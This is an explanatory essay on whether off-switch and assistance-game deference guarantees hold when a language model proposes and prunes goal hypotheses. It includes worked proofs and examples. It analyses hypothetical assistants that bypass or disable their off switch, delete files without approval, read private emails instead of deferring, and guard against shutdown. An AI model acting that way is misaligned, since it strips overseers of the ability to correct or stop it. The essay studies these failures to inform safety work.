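# Whether assistance-game safety guarantees hold when a language model supplies the goal hypotheses

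## Assistance games and language models that propose goals

An assistance game is a mathematical model of helping someone without knowing exactly what they want. The two players, a person and an artificial assistant, receive the same reward, but at the start only the person knows what earns it. The assistant has to work this out from what the person says and does, and often has to act while it is still unsure.

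Assistance games matter for AI safety because an assistant that is unsure of the person's goal, and treats the person's reactions as evidence about it, has a reason to ask, wait for an answer and leave its off switch alone. There is a proof of this for an assistant that holds a fixed list of possible goals, including the true one, and updates exact probabilities. In many newer assistants, a language model writes the list during the conversation, cuts it short and scores the remaining goals by rough judgment. The proof does not cover these assistants, so showing how much reason they still have to accept oversight requires separate argument and evidence.

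### The game

The standard definition comes from Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, whose title is the other common name for the game. Its parts are:

- a set S of world states, and a set of actions for each player;
- a transition rule T, which gives the probability of the next state from the current state and both players' actions;
- a set Θ of possible goals, where θ stands for the person's actual one;
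- a reward function R, which pays both players the same amount depending on the state, their actions and θ;
- a prior P₀, the probabilities of the possible starting states and goals;
- a discount factor γ, which makes later rewards count for less.

The game begins with a random draw of the starting state and θ from P₀. Both players know P₀, but only the person sees θ. At each step, both see the state, choose their actions and observe what the other did. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the best joint play needs only the current state and the assistant's belief, meaning the probabilities it gives to the possible goals. Those probabilities therefore contain everything the assistant uses from what it has learned about the person, including any mistakes.

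Assistance games hide the goal from the machine so that nobody has to specify it correctly in advance. The usual way to build a goal-directed machine is to write down a goal for it to maximise, and people write goals down badly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues open with Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that we had better be sure a machine's purpose is the one we really desire. They add the example of a vacuum robot that earns reward for cleaning up dirt, and so does best by dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again.

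It also gives the person a reason to teach the robot. In an example from the same paper, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.51 and she is working alone, she would make two paperclips, which are worth 1.02 to her, while one of each is worth 1.00. If the robot assumes she chose as she would when working alone, and it started with every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely, it now estimates θ at about 0.75. It makes 90 paperclips, worth 45.9 to her. If she had made one of each, and the robot had inferred that she was nearly indifferent, it would have made 50 of each, worth 50 to her. What the robot can infer from an action depends on what the person would have done under other goals.

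### Beliefs about goals

Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, use a household simulation in which a person puts three plates on a table and then says, "Could you get the forks and knives?" The assistant has to infer how many. Suppose it considers three goals, with these invented numbers:

| Goal | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
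|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner for two | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dinner for three | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.86 |
| Dinner for four | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.14 |

The prior is the probability the assistant gave each goal before the person acted. The likelihood is how probable her behaviour would be if that goal were the true one. For example, someone expecting two guests would not lay three plates, but someone expecting four might stop for cutlery before fetching the last plate. Bayes' rule gives the posterior by multiplying the prior and likelihood columns and rescaling the results so that they sum to one.

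The hypothesis space is the set of goals the assistant can assign probability to, here two, three or four diners. The support is the set of goals whose current probability is above zero, and after the request it contains only three and four. If the person is expecting six, the assistant cannot learn this from any amount of evidence, because six has probability zero and multiplying zero by anything gives zero. Daniel Filan, interviewing Hadfield-Menell on the podcast AXRP, remarked that Bayesian inference can recover from a prior that is off by a factor of two, but not from leaving the true hypothesis out of the support.

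The likelihood column can also be wrong. It is a model of the person, and a bad model yields a bad posterior even from a perfect list of goals. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) formalizes the paperclip lesson: how the assistant should update its belief depends on the person's whole policy (what she would do under each goal) as well as on the action the assistant saw.

### The off-switch game

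*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduced the question of oversight to one decision. The assistant has an action in mind and three possible moves. It can act at once, bypassing the person. It can switch itself off, which is worth zero. Or it can defer, which means telling the person what it would like to do and waiting for her to either allow the action or press the off switch.

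If the person knows what she wants and chooses accordingly, she stops the action only when it would do harm, so deferring to her prevents the bad outcomes and keeps the good ones. A person who pressed the switch at random would give the assistant no such reason to defer. The deference incentive, Δ, is the expected value of deferring minus that of the better of the other two moves, all calculated from the assistant's own beliefs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that Δ is never negative when the person chooses rationally.

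The gain from waiting comes entirely from disagreement among the goals that the assistant still thinks possible. If the action is good under all of them, waiting is worth exactly as much as acting and Δ is zero. Filan called this kind of deference calculated, because the assistant weighs how informative a stop would be against how sure it is of its plan. He worried that the deference might be brittle if the assistant were wrong about what the person wants.

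### Why the list needs a language model

Most published assistance games avoided the problem of the goal list by being small. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work as having around ten or fewer possible goals, such as collecting lemons or gemstones in a small grid. Its own assistant helps a player build a house in Minecraft, with about 10^400 possible houses, and it reduced the number of actions that real players needed. So a fixed hypothesis space can work even when it is very large. But every goal in that space is an arrangement of ten block types in an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, and no such arrangement can express a player's wish to build the roof herself. The theory also assumes a fixed space, and *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) still starts from a preference space of known size N.

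Ordinary requests do not fit the standard assistance game. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes a shopper who begins with "buy cake ingredients", narrows that to a vanilla cake for 12, adds "no dairy" after a question and later names brands. Nobody could have listed those goals before the conversation. They also change during it, whereas the standard game holds θ fixed, so Ma and colleagues replace the single θ with a set of goals that can grow and shrink.

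Unnoticed omissions are probably the worse problem. On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell gave the example of Facebook, which measures how much people engage with the site but not how much they regret it.

A language model is the obvious substitute for a predefined space of goals. Given a transcript, it can write down plausible goals for shopping, cooking or code in plain words that people can read. Some evidence suggests that people infer goals in a similar way. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024), participants guessed which word someone was spelling with lettered blocks. A model that drew candidates from simple cues and then tested them by Bayesian reasoning predicted these guesses better than exact inference over hundreds of goals. It was about as accurate as exact inference at identifying the word, with a fraction of the computation. It also reproduced people's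 garden-path errors, in which a misleading early cue brings the wrong candidates to mind. The model drew its candidates from statistics about which subgoals occur together, not from a language model, but an assistant that tests only the goals it generates could make the same error.

### Propose, score, prune, then act or ask

The systems differ in detail, but the general design has four steps, and each departs from exact inference in its own way.

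A language-model call, the proposer, reads the situation and writes candidate goals. Exact inference would start from a prior over the whole hypothesis space, but the proposer supplies only a handful of goals, and any goal it does not write has probability zero for the moment. The standard correction for a biased sample divides each candidate's weight by the probability that the proposer would have produced it. That probability is hard to compute because one goal can be worded in countless ways. *Verbalized Particle Posterior* (2026) presents a method for inference over natural-language hypotheses that only samples from the language model's prior, because computing a given hypothesis's prior probability is intractable. Evidence may also be counted twice, because the proposer has usually read the same conversation that the next step uses to weight the goals. One remark can then both put a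 goal on the list and raise its weight.

The scorer then gives each candidate goal a weight, which replaces prior times likelihood. Designs differ in where they use a language model. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues keep a short hand-written goal list and use a language model only to estimate how probable the person's words are, given what she means to ask for. Because they can enumerate every goal, their update is exact relative to their model. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), which describes a robot arm under joystick control, instead uses a language model to propose goals. It scores each goal geometrically, by how closely the joystick motion lines up with the help the robot would give for that goal. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, use a language model for both jobs. It rates in words how well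 each goal fits the conversation, and the rating stands in for a log-likelihood. They prefer this to the model's own token probabilities, which typos and text length can sway.

Even when the set of goals is fixed, a language model can score them in different ways. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) compares scoring each goal in a separate call with scoring them all in one call, and compares both methods with an exact Bayesian calculation.

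Pruning removes low-scoring goals and rescales the rest, whereas exact inference keeps a goal at 1% until evidence changes its probability. Pruning the dinner for four from the table above raises the dinner for three from 86% to 100%, although the person has said nothing new. The pruned goal can return only if the proposer writes it again. Some systems also prune on grounds other than probability. *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2024), an earlier version of Ma and colleagues' method, removes goals deemed "unlikely, undesirable, or unsafe". That may be a sensible filter on what an assistant does, but it is a mistake as an inference about the person, because people sometimes want undesirable things.

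Finally, the system decides whether to act or ask a question. Planning exactly over every future question, answer and action is intractable, so Nguyen-Hien and colleagues look only one question ahead. Their assistant simulates the answers a user might give and estimates how much they would improve its next action (the value of information). It asks a question when that gain outweighs the burden on the user. The simulated users hold only goals from the assistant's current list, so the estimate largely leaves out the benefit of discovering an unlisted goal.

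Other systems don't make this comparison. The robot arm helps with whichever goal is most likely, though the person still holds the joystick. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) uses Ma and colleagues' method as a baseline in a similar way, turning the most probable goal into the next action. When an assistant acts only on the most likely goal, its remaining uncertainty doesn't affect what it does.

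Ma and colleagues write that exact inference in the open-ended game is intractable, and they make "no claims of optimality or convergence" for their approximation.

### Three questions about deference

To ask whether an assistant "would defer" is to run together three questions:

- Does deferring come out best by the assistant's own beliefs?
- Is deferring good for the person?
- When the person stops the assistant, does it draw the right conclusion?

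In the textbook assistance game, the answers agree because the assistant's starting probabilities and its model of the person are both correct. The action that is best according to the assistant's beliefs is therefore also best for the person on average, and the assistant correctly interprets a stop as evidence about what the person wants. Without correct beliefs, any combination of answers is possible.

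An assistant is sometimes right to judge that deferring would be bad. In their off-switch paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. Limited information can also remove the incentive to defer. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that when the assistant and the person see different parts of the situation, the assistant may do better, in its own judgment, to disable the switch, even if the person is perfectly rational.

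In other cases, the assistant's beliefs can lead it not to defer even though deferring would be better for the person. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a robot that receives orders but may disobey them when it estimates that the person would prefer something else. When the robot had a correct model of a person whose orders didn't always match her preferences, the best such robot served her better than a blindly obedient one would. When the model lacked features that she cared about, the robot obeyed less than it should have, and she could be better off with one that simply followed orders.

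A stronger incentive to defer can also harm the person's interests. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making an assistant more uncertain than the evidence warrants raises this incentive, Δ, but past a point lowers the value the assistant delivers. Greater deference in a test therefore does not show that the person benefits, and a high helpfulness score does not show that the assistant would defer.

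An assistant can defer correctly to a person and still learn the wrong thing when she stops it. In the dining table example, the assistant rightly shows the person three sets of cutlery, and she says no. She wants the good silver, but the assistant's list of possible goals now contains only dinners for three and for four, so it concludes that she is expecting four and fetches another set. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, points out that if the assistant's prior or reward function is wrong, its posterior will also be wrong and will not converge on the truth. In his examples, the error also makes the assistant fail to defer. An assistant with a sign error in its reward function calculates that continuing is better than stopping, whichever goal the person has, and ignores the order to shut down.

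## What the off-switch proof requires

The proof that an uncertain assistant has reason to leave its off switch alone takes a few lines of arithmetic. It requires weaker assumptions about the assistant's beliefs, and stronger ones about the person, than people often think.

Write U for what the proposed action is worth to the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give both players the same payoffs:

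| Assistant's move | If the person presses the switch | If she allows the action |
|---|---|---|
| Defer | 0 | U |
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

"The Off-Switch Game" calls a person rational if she allows the assistant's action whenever its utility to her, U, is zero or more and stops it whenever U is negative. Theorem 1 states that if the person is rational, the assistant's incentive to defer to her, Δ, is never negative, and that Δ is above zero if the assistant thinks the action might be good and might also be bad.

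### The proof

Let G be the expected gain from good outcomes, which is the probability that the action is good multiplied by its average value when it is good. Let L be the expected loss from bad ones, which is the probability that the action is bad multiplied by its average harm when it is bad.

1. Acting at once brings the good outcomes and the bad ones, so it is worth G − L.
2. Switching off is worth 0.
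3. Deferring is worth G, because a rational person lets every good action through and turns every bad one into zero.
4. If G is at least as large as L, the best alternative to deferring is to act, and Δ is G − (G − L), which is L.
5. If G is smaller than L, the best alternative is to switch off, and Δ is G − 0, which is G.

So Δ is the smaller of G and L. Since neither G nor L can be negative, Δ is at least zero, and it is positive exactly when both G and L are positive.

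Here is an illustration with invented numbers. An assistant is tidying a research group's server and could delete a folder of old files. It considers three goals that the person might have:

| Goal | Probability | Value of deleting | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free disk space | 0.70 | +10 | +7 |
| Cut costs | 0.20 | +5 | +1 |
| Keep results reproducible | 0.10 | −20 | −2 |

G is 8 and L is 2. Deleting at once is worth 6 and deferring is worth 8, so the incentive to defer, Δ, is 2. All of that incentive comes from the least likely goal on the list, because that is the only goal under which the person would say no to the deletion.

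None of the five steps depends on the probabilities being accurate. Suppose the assistant has them backwards, with 0.10 on disk space and 0.70 on reproducibility. Deleting is now worth −12, switching off 0 and deferring 2, so Δ is 2 again. An assistant that takes the person to be rational finds Δ to be zero or more under any coherent belief, however wrong, because deferring to her is at least as good as either alternative for every possible value of U. (An assistant whose probabilities contradict each other may still miscalculate.) The person need not actually be rational either, since Δ depends only on the assistant's model of her.

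A wrong belief can bring Δ down to zero, for instance by leaving out every goal under which the action is bad. Theorem 1 still holds at zero, but it gives little protection, because deleting the files without asking is then as good a move as deferring. Asking usually carries some penalty, if only the person's time, and any penalty breaks the tie in favour of acting. With Δ at 2, the assistant still defers as long as the penalty is below 2. The guarantee that Δ is never negative is therefore weak, and the useful guarantee, that Δ is strictly positive, requires a belief that gives some probability to both good and bad outcomes.

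### The value of information

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their reasoning exactly analogous to a theorem about free information. The statistician I. J. Good proved a well-known version in 1967, which Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, sets out before questioning how far it applies to AI. An agent must choose one action f from a fixed set, and can first learn which of several mutually exclusive facts E is true. Writing p(E) for the probability of each fact and EU for expected utility, Good's inequality is

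Σ p(E) · max EU(f given E) ≥ max EU(f)

where the sum runs over the possible facts and each maximum over the available actions. The left side is the value of learning first and then choosing, and the right side is the value of choosing now. To see why it holds, notice that an agent who has learned E could ignore it and do what looked best beforehand, which on average would earn exactly the right side. Choosing the best action for each E can only improve on that.

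In the off-switch game, the robot learns whether U is negative from the person's answer. If a rational person says yes to the action, the robot does best to act, and if she says no, it does best to stop. Letting her decide therefore has the same result as hearing her answer and then choosing, so Δ is the value of the information in her answer.

Good's theorem itself requires that the act of learning not lower the agent's utility, and that it not change the agent's options or the values of the outcomes. The agent must also be certain that it will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best action. Neth notes that the requirement of unchanged options and values could fail when an assistant makes a proposal, since the proposal might change what the person wants.

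### When the person makes mistakes

Now suppose the person gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether deleting the files would be good or bad. Deferring then keeps a share 1 − e of the gain and lets through a share e of the loss, so it is worth 8(1 − e) − 2e = 8 − 10e, and Δ = 2 − 10e. The incentive to defer disappears at e = 1/5. Above that error rate, the assistant calculates that deleting without asking serves her better.

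For any G and L, deference ends when e reaches the smaller of the two divided by their sum. The more one-sided the assistant's belief, the less human error it will tolerate. In Neth's example, an assistant called Rob may book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, so it is 90% sure that she would like it. Booking without asking has an expected value of 40, and deferring to an Alice who never errs has an expected value of 40.5. If her answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob does better to book without asking. A bad audio channel could cause that many errors, and so could Alice lying about what she wants or deceiving herself about it. Neth thinks the last two would be harder to fix.

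Wrongly refusing and wrongly approving have very different effects, which becomes clear in Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*. They reduce the assistant's choice to five numbers:

- the probability that the action is good;
- its average value if it is good;
- its average value if it is bad;
- the probability that the person decides correctly if it is good;
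- the probability that she decides correctly if it is bad.

The theorem as printed has an error in its subscripts, but the formula in the proof is correct. It implies that acting beats deferring when G times the chance that she wrongly stops a good action exceeds L times the chance that she rightly stops a bad one.

Needless refusals reduce the assistant's incentive to ask. In the file example, the assistant has no reason to ask a person who catches every bad deletion but refuses more than a quarter of the good ones. If she instead approves every good deletion and nine in ten bad ones, Δ is still 0.2. Careless approval is bad for her, but it doesn't make asking worse than acting, because an assistant that leans towards deleting would have deleted the files anyway.

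In the model by Wängberg and colleagues, a mistaken person is one who picks the worse option for herself. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, find this counterintuitive and also object that the assistant never learns what the person prefers. In their own version, the assistant learns her preferences from comparisons she has made, and she tends to choose at random when two options are close in value. They conclude that with such a person, an assistant will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about her utility.

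Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had modelled error in a similar way. Their noisy person allows an action worth U with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where β measures how error-prone she is. At β = 0 she is rational, and as β grows without limit her choice becomes a coin toss. Her mistakes concentrate where little is at stake. With β = 5 in the file example, she wrongly stops a deletion worth +10 about 12% of the time and one worth +5 about 27% of the time, but allows the one worth −20 less than 2% of the time. Δ falls from 2 to about 0.86, nearly all of it because of needless refusals. At β = 10 it is negative.

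The five-number summary is exact only if the person's error rate among good actions doesn't depend on how good they are, and their error rate among bad actions doesn't depend on how bad they are. Wängberg and colleagues present it as valid for any pattern of human error. For the noisy person at β = 5, the summary gives a Δ of about 0.74, which is only slightly off, and it is still a good guide to which mistakes matter.

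For an assistant whose belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a formula that separates the two forces at work:

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C)

C is the event that the person overrules what the assistant would have done by itself. The second term is the value that would be lost if her overruling had nothing to do with U. The first term multiplies the assistant's uncertainty by π′, the slope of π, which measures how much more readily she allows an action as it gets better. Deferring is better when her choices follow her interests closely enough, and the assistant is unsure enough, for the first term to outweigh the second.

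When the assistant is certain of U, deferring has no benefit to offset the person's mistakes. By Corollary 1 in the same paper, such an assistant has reason to defer only to a perfectly rational person. If U is positive, Δ is −U multiplied by the chance that the person stops the action, and if U is negative, Δ is U multiplied by the chance that she allows it. (The paper prints these two cases the wrong way round.) If the assistant is sure that deleting the files is worth 6 and expects one needless refusal in a hundred, Δ is −0.06, a tiny disadvantage but enough for the assistant to bypass her.

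### Deferring and listening

Neth points out that when a person can err, deferring to them is different from learning from them. An assistant that defers gives up the option of going ahead after the person says no. Good's theorem applies to an agent that keeps all its options, so it doesn't cover an assistant that defers.

In the file example with an error rate of 25%, deferring is worth 5.5, less than the 6 from deleting at once. Listening to the answer and then deciding is also worth 6. But after a no, the assistant still expects deletion to be worth about 1.7, so it deletes the files whatever she says, and her answer has no value to it. Deferring stops being worthwhile at an error rate of 20%, the same rate at which the assistant would start to overrule a no.

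An assistant that asks a question in a chat window and then decides for itself is listening to the person, whereas a switch that cuts the power takes the decision away from the assistant. If the person never errs, both arrangements lead to the same behaviour, so the original game doesn't need to distinguish them. Real people do err, so the fact that an assistant asks more questions is poor evidence that it would accept the answers.

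The off-switch game was attractive because designers would not have to specify the right reward function; the assistant would defer whatever it believed. Neth argues that if human answers can mislead, whether the assistant defers depends on its prior, and a correct prior over human preferences is presumably as hard to specify as a correct reward function. Neth borrows an example from Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper, of a plan that would stop climate change but permanently turn the sky orange. An assistant confident enough in the plan, and slightly unsure of getting a true answer, would carry it out without asking.

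But high stakes can also give the assistant more reason to defer. Suppose it gives such a plan a 99% chance of being worth +10 and a 1% chance of being worth −500. Then G is 9.9 and L is 5, and the assistant would defer unless the person erred more than about a third of the time. Recognising that a grave harm is possible gives the assistant a strong reason to ask, even if the probability is low. The orange-sky case is therefore dangerous when the assistant assigns almost no probability to the harm.

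### When the person cannot see enough

To be "rational" in Theorem 1, the person has to know both what she wants and what the action would do. Someone who cares about reproducibility might approve the deletion because she has forgotten that the folder holds the raw data.

In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, which lets the two players see different things, the main example is also about deleting files. The person's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant has some code that will do the job on one version, again with equal probability, and only the assistant knows which. Running it pays both of them:

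| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, the person can base her decision only on her version number. On 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so she stops it. On 2.0 it is worth +2 on average, so she allows it. The average value over all four cases is then 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code at once and waits only when the code is modern, the average can rise to 7/4. No other pair of policies does as well, so the best policy for the assistant is sometimes to act without approval, even though the person is perfectly rational.

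In a more general form of the original result, some optimal policy has the assistant always defer to the person if its observations add nothing to hers, or if it can tell her everything it has observed. When neither condition holds, more information doesn't reliably produce more deference. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, letting the person see the full version number instead of its first digit raises the average payoff from 1 to 4/3, and the assistant goes from always waiting to acting alone on one type of code. Giving the assistant more messages to send can also make it defer less if it still can't convey everything it has observed.

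An assistant that speaks in sentences can communicate far more than the assistants in these examples and could in principle describe the folder before asking about it, but a one-line request for approval doesn't meet the condition.

### When the assistant does not value learning

Neth also challenges the assumptions about the assistant. Good's theorem applies to an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule, but designers might have reasons to build something else. An assistant that gives extra weight to worst cases can prefer not to learn, because new evidence might mislead it. An assistant that uses ranges of probability instead of exact figures can also prefer not to learn.

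The agent must also be certain that it will update properly, which is a demanding requirement. Exact Bayesian updating is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general, and real systems will approximate it. An advanced agent would also know that physical machines go wrong. Neth cites a proof that if an agent has any chance of failing to update properly, there is some decision in which it should turn down free information. This result is relevant to assistants that use a language model as scorer, since their updates are approximate by design.

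How much this weakens the proof depends on whether the person or the assistant makes the final decision. If the person's answer takes effect automatically, the assistant doesn't need to update its beliefs, and deferring to a rational person is at least as good as the alternatives in every case, so an agent that focuses on worst cases has no reason not to defer. Neth acknowledges in a footnote that the argument about unwelcome information applies when the assistant hears the answer and then decides, while the argument about misleading answers applies when the answer takes effect by itself, so a hard-wired switch avoids only the first objection.

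Proving that an agent should refuse to learn in some decisions doesn't show that such decisions are common. Neth replies that a single failure could be irreversible, and that nobody has given good reason to think failures are rare. The second point seems right at least for human error, since people often say misleading things about their preferences. Neth concludes that a guarantee based on strong assumptions may cover few real systems, while weakening the assumptions to cover many systems leaves little guaranteed.

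### Fully updated deference

The objections so far concern a single decision. Another objection, about what happens over time, applies even if the assistant's beliefs are exact and the person is reliable.

As the assistant learns what the person wants, Δ shrinks. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that an assistant unsure of its target may do better to learn it by observing people than to let them shut it down, and that it no longer needs them once it has learned all it can. The off-switch game leaves this option out because the assistant's only source of information is the press of the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list this as an important limitation, and write that an assistant with other sources might have reason to disable the switch, learn from those sources and then decide.

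In the file example, suppose the assistant has the extra option of learning the person's goal, with no penalty, by reading the group's emails. It would then delete the files only when that was good for her, and this option is worth 8. Deferring to a person who errs with probability e is worth 8 − 10e. The two options are equal if she never errs. If e is above zero, deferring is worth less, so the assistant would rely on its own research instead.

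In *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander illustrates the objection with an AI that is certain people want the universe filled with paperclips and unsure only of the colour. When people try to shut it down, warning that it might use the wrong colour, it asks which colour they prefer and carries on. The AI is uncertain about what people want and learns from them, but nothing it could learn would make it stop.

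Alexander put the objection, which originated at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), to Russell and published Russell's exchange with MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky. Russell answered that an assistant starting from a broad prior will act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing as long as it has more to learn. He added that if it plans to "do nothing and keep watching", it has reason to announce that too, unless it is certain that people would let it. Yudkowsky replied that the assistant will stop asking once it expects no further evidence worth gathering, even if it is still uncertain, and that because it can foresee that point, it has reason to protect itself beforehand.

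The fading incentive is of little concern if the assistant learns correctly. Δ falls because L, the expected harm that the person's veto would prevent, falls. As the assistant learns what she wants, there is less harm for her to prevent, so she loses little when it stops asking.

But the reply treats the L in the assistant's calculation as if it were the harm she actually faces. Learning reduces both only if it leads the assistant to the true goal, which requires that goal to have had some probability at the start. Russell's defence depends on this condition. He said the paperclip disaster could happen only if the prior gave zero probability to every goal except paperclips in a few colours. He added that a goal close to the true one would probably be good enough, because an assistant pursuing a goal that delivers 99.9% of the benefit would still leave people much better off than their own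 unaided efforts would. Yudkowsky doubted that any learning rule people know how to write down would get that close. Alexander declined to judge between them, but said they disagreed about whether the assistant could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nothing can correct.

Suppose the person needs the old files as evidence in a lawsuit, a goal that isn't on the assistant's list. She has been talking all week about the crowded server, and the assistant now assigns probability 0.989 to freeing disk space, 0.010 to cutting costs and 0.001 to reproducibility. L and Δ have both fallen to 0.02. The assistant will delete the files without asking if the penalty for asking exceeds 0.02, or if it estimates that she answers wrongly more than about 0.2% of the time. Its probabilities and Δ would be exactly the same if she only wanted the disk space.

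## What happens when the true goal is missing or underweighted

Suppose the assistant that might delete the research group's old files keeps only its two likeliest goals. It drops the third and rescales the rest:

| Goal | Full list | Short list | Value of deleting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free disk space | 0.70 | 0.78 | +10 |
| Cut costs | 0.20 | 0.22 | +5 |
| Keep results reproducible | 0.10 | dropped | −20 |

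Under its new belief, the assistant values deleting the files at once and deferring equally, at 8.89, because it expects the person to say yes whichever goal she has. The incentive to defer, Δ, has fallen from 2 to 0, the lowest value that Theorem 1 allows, so the assistant will delete without asking if asking carries any penalty or if there is any chance that she would refuse by mistake. With the full list of goals, it would have tolerated an error rate of almost one in five.

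If the full list was accurate, deleting without asking is still worth 6 to the person on average, and deferring is still worth 8.

### How much a cut can change the incentive

There is a limit to the damage. Suppose no outcome is better than M or worse than −M, and the cut removes goals whose probabilities add up to d. Then Δ changes by at most M × d, for the following reasons:

1. With a rational person, Δ is the smaller of G, the expected gain from good outcomes, and L, the expected loss from bad ones.
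2. Let G_short be the gain calculated from the goals that remain, and G_cut the gain calculated from the dropped goals alone, each with probabilities rescaled to sum to one. The gain on the full list is (1 − d) × G_short + d × G_cut, so it differs from G_short by d × (G_cut − G_short).
3. Both gains lie between 0 and M, so the difference is at most M × d in either direction. The same holds for L.
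4. If two numbers each move by at most M × d, the smaller of them also moves by at most M × d.

In the file example, M is 20 and d is 0.10, so the limit is 2. Δ falls by the full 2 because the dropped goal has the worst possible outcome and the remaining goals have no bad outcomes.

The limit is the same if the person errs at a fixed rate e. Δ is then the smaller of G(1 − e) − Le and L(1 − e) − Ge. Each is an average of values between −eM and (1 − e)M, a range that still has width M.

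An assistant that knew M and d could use this to check its own short list. If the list gave a Δ of 3 and M × d was 2, deferring would also be best on the full list. But the assistant can know d only for goals that it scored before dropping them, and only as accurately as it scored them. If the proposer never wrote a goal, the assistant has no score for it and no record of how much probability was left out. How often proposers miss goals is a question for experiments. M is also largest where safety matters most. If the worst outcome is −20,000, dropping 0.01% of the probability can lower Δ by 2.

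### Why pruning removes the rare, costly goals

Dropping a goal doesn't always weaken deference. If the assistant drops "cut costs" instead, Δ rises from 2 to 2.5, because the reproducibility goal gains weight along with the disk-space goal. But dropping the least likely goals will more often weaken deference than strengthen it.

Part of the reason is that the assistant chose its action to suit the goals it considers likely. The goals under which that action does harm will therefore mostly be unlikely ones, which pruning removes first. The pruning rule also ignores stakes. Each goal contributes its probability times its value to the calculation, which in the file example is, in magnitude, 7 for disk space, 2 for reproducibility and 1 for costs. Reproducibility matters twice as much as costs but ranks last by probability. A harm of −200 at 1%, or of −2,000 at 0.1%, would also contribute 2,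 and a 5% cutoff would remove either.

Short lists matter much less when mistakes are easy to undo. If deleted files stayed in a recycling bin for a month, the harm might be −1 instead of −20, and dropping the reproducibility goal would lower Δ by only 0.1.

### How an objection gets misread

Suppose the designers make the assistant ask anyway, or the person interrupts it, and she says "stop". Deleting is good under every goal on the short list, so the assistant has to explain the "stop" some other way.

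If the assistant believed the user never made mistakes, it could not explain the stop. The stop would have probability zero under every goal it considers, so Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero, and that failure would be hard to overlook. But designers generally allow for human error, so the assistant can explain the stop as a mistake.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. The assistant thinks the person is either reliable, giving the wrong answer 1% of the time, or careless, giving it 30% of the time. It starts out 90% sure that she is reliable. By the short list, a stop can only be a mistake, so the probability that she is careless becomes

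(0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.77

A second stop raises it to 99% if the assistant treats her mistakes as independent. The assistant's estimate of the value of deleting stays at 8.89.

With the full list, the same word has the opposite effect. Averaged over the two kinds of person, the probability of hearing "stop" is about 0.96 if deleting is harmful and about 0.04 if it is good. Hearing it once therefore raises the probability that deleting is harmful from 10% to 73% and lowers the expected value of deleting from 6 to about −12.

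The short-list assistant also becomes less willing to ask next time. It expects her to be wrong 4% of the time at first and 30% of the time by the second stop. Its Δ falls from −0.35 to −2.1 and then to −2.6, so each objection gives it more reason to bypass her.

### Why more evidence does not help

More observations won't help if the true goal is missing from the hypotheses. The statistician Robert Berk showed in 1966 that when none of the hypotheses is true, the Bayesian posterior settles on the one whose predictions are closest to what happens, provided the observations are independent and some technical conditions hold. Closeness here means low Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution predicts data from another.

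Suppose the person does need the files and stops the deletion 99% of the time. On the short list, "reliable" predicts a stop 1% of the time and "careless" predicts one 30% of the time. Both predictions are far too low, but 30% is closer to 99%, so each stop makes the assistant more certain that she is careless. After three stops, the assistant is 99.97% sure.

Bayes' rule only compares hypotheses with each other. Even a careless person would wrongly say "stop" five times in a row only about once in 400 tries, which ought to raise doubts about the assistant's whole list of hypotheses. The assistant's posterior doesn't reflect those doubts, because the alternative on the list makes five "stop"s even less likely. By contrast, Milli and colleagues' proof that a robot can eventually learn what a person prefers assumes that the robot's prior gives the true preferences some probability.

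### Corrections about something the robot cannot represent

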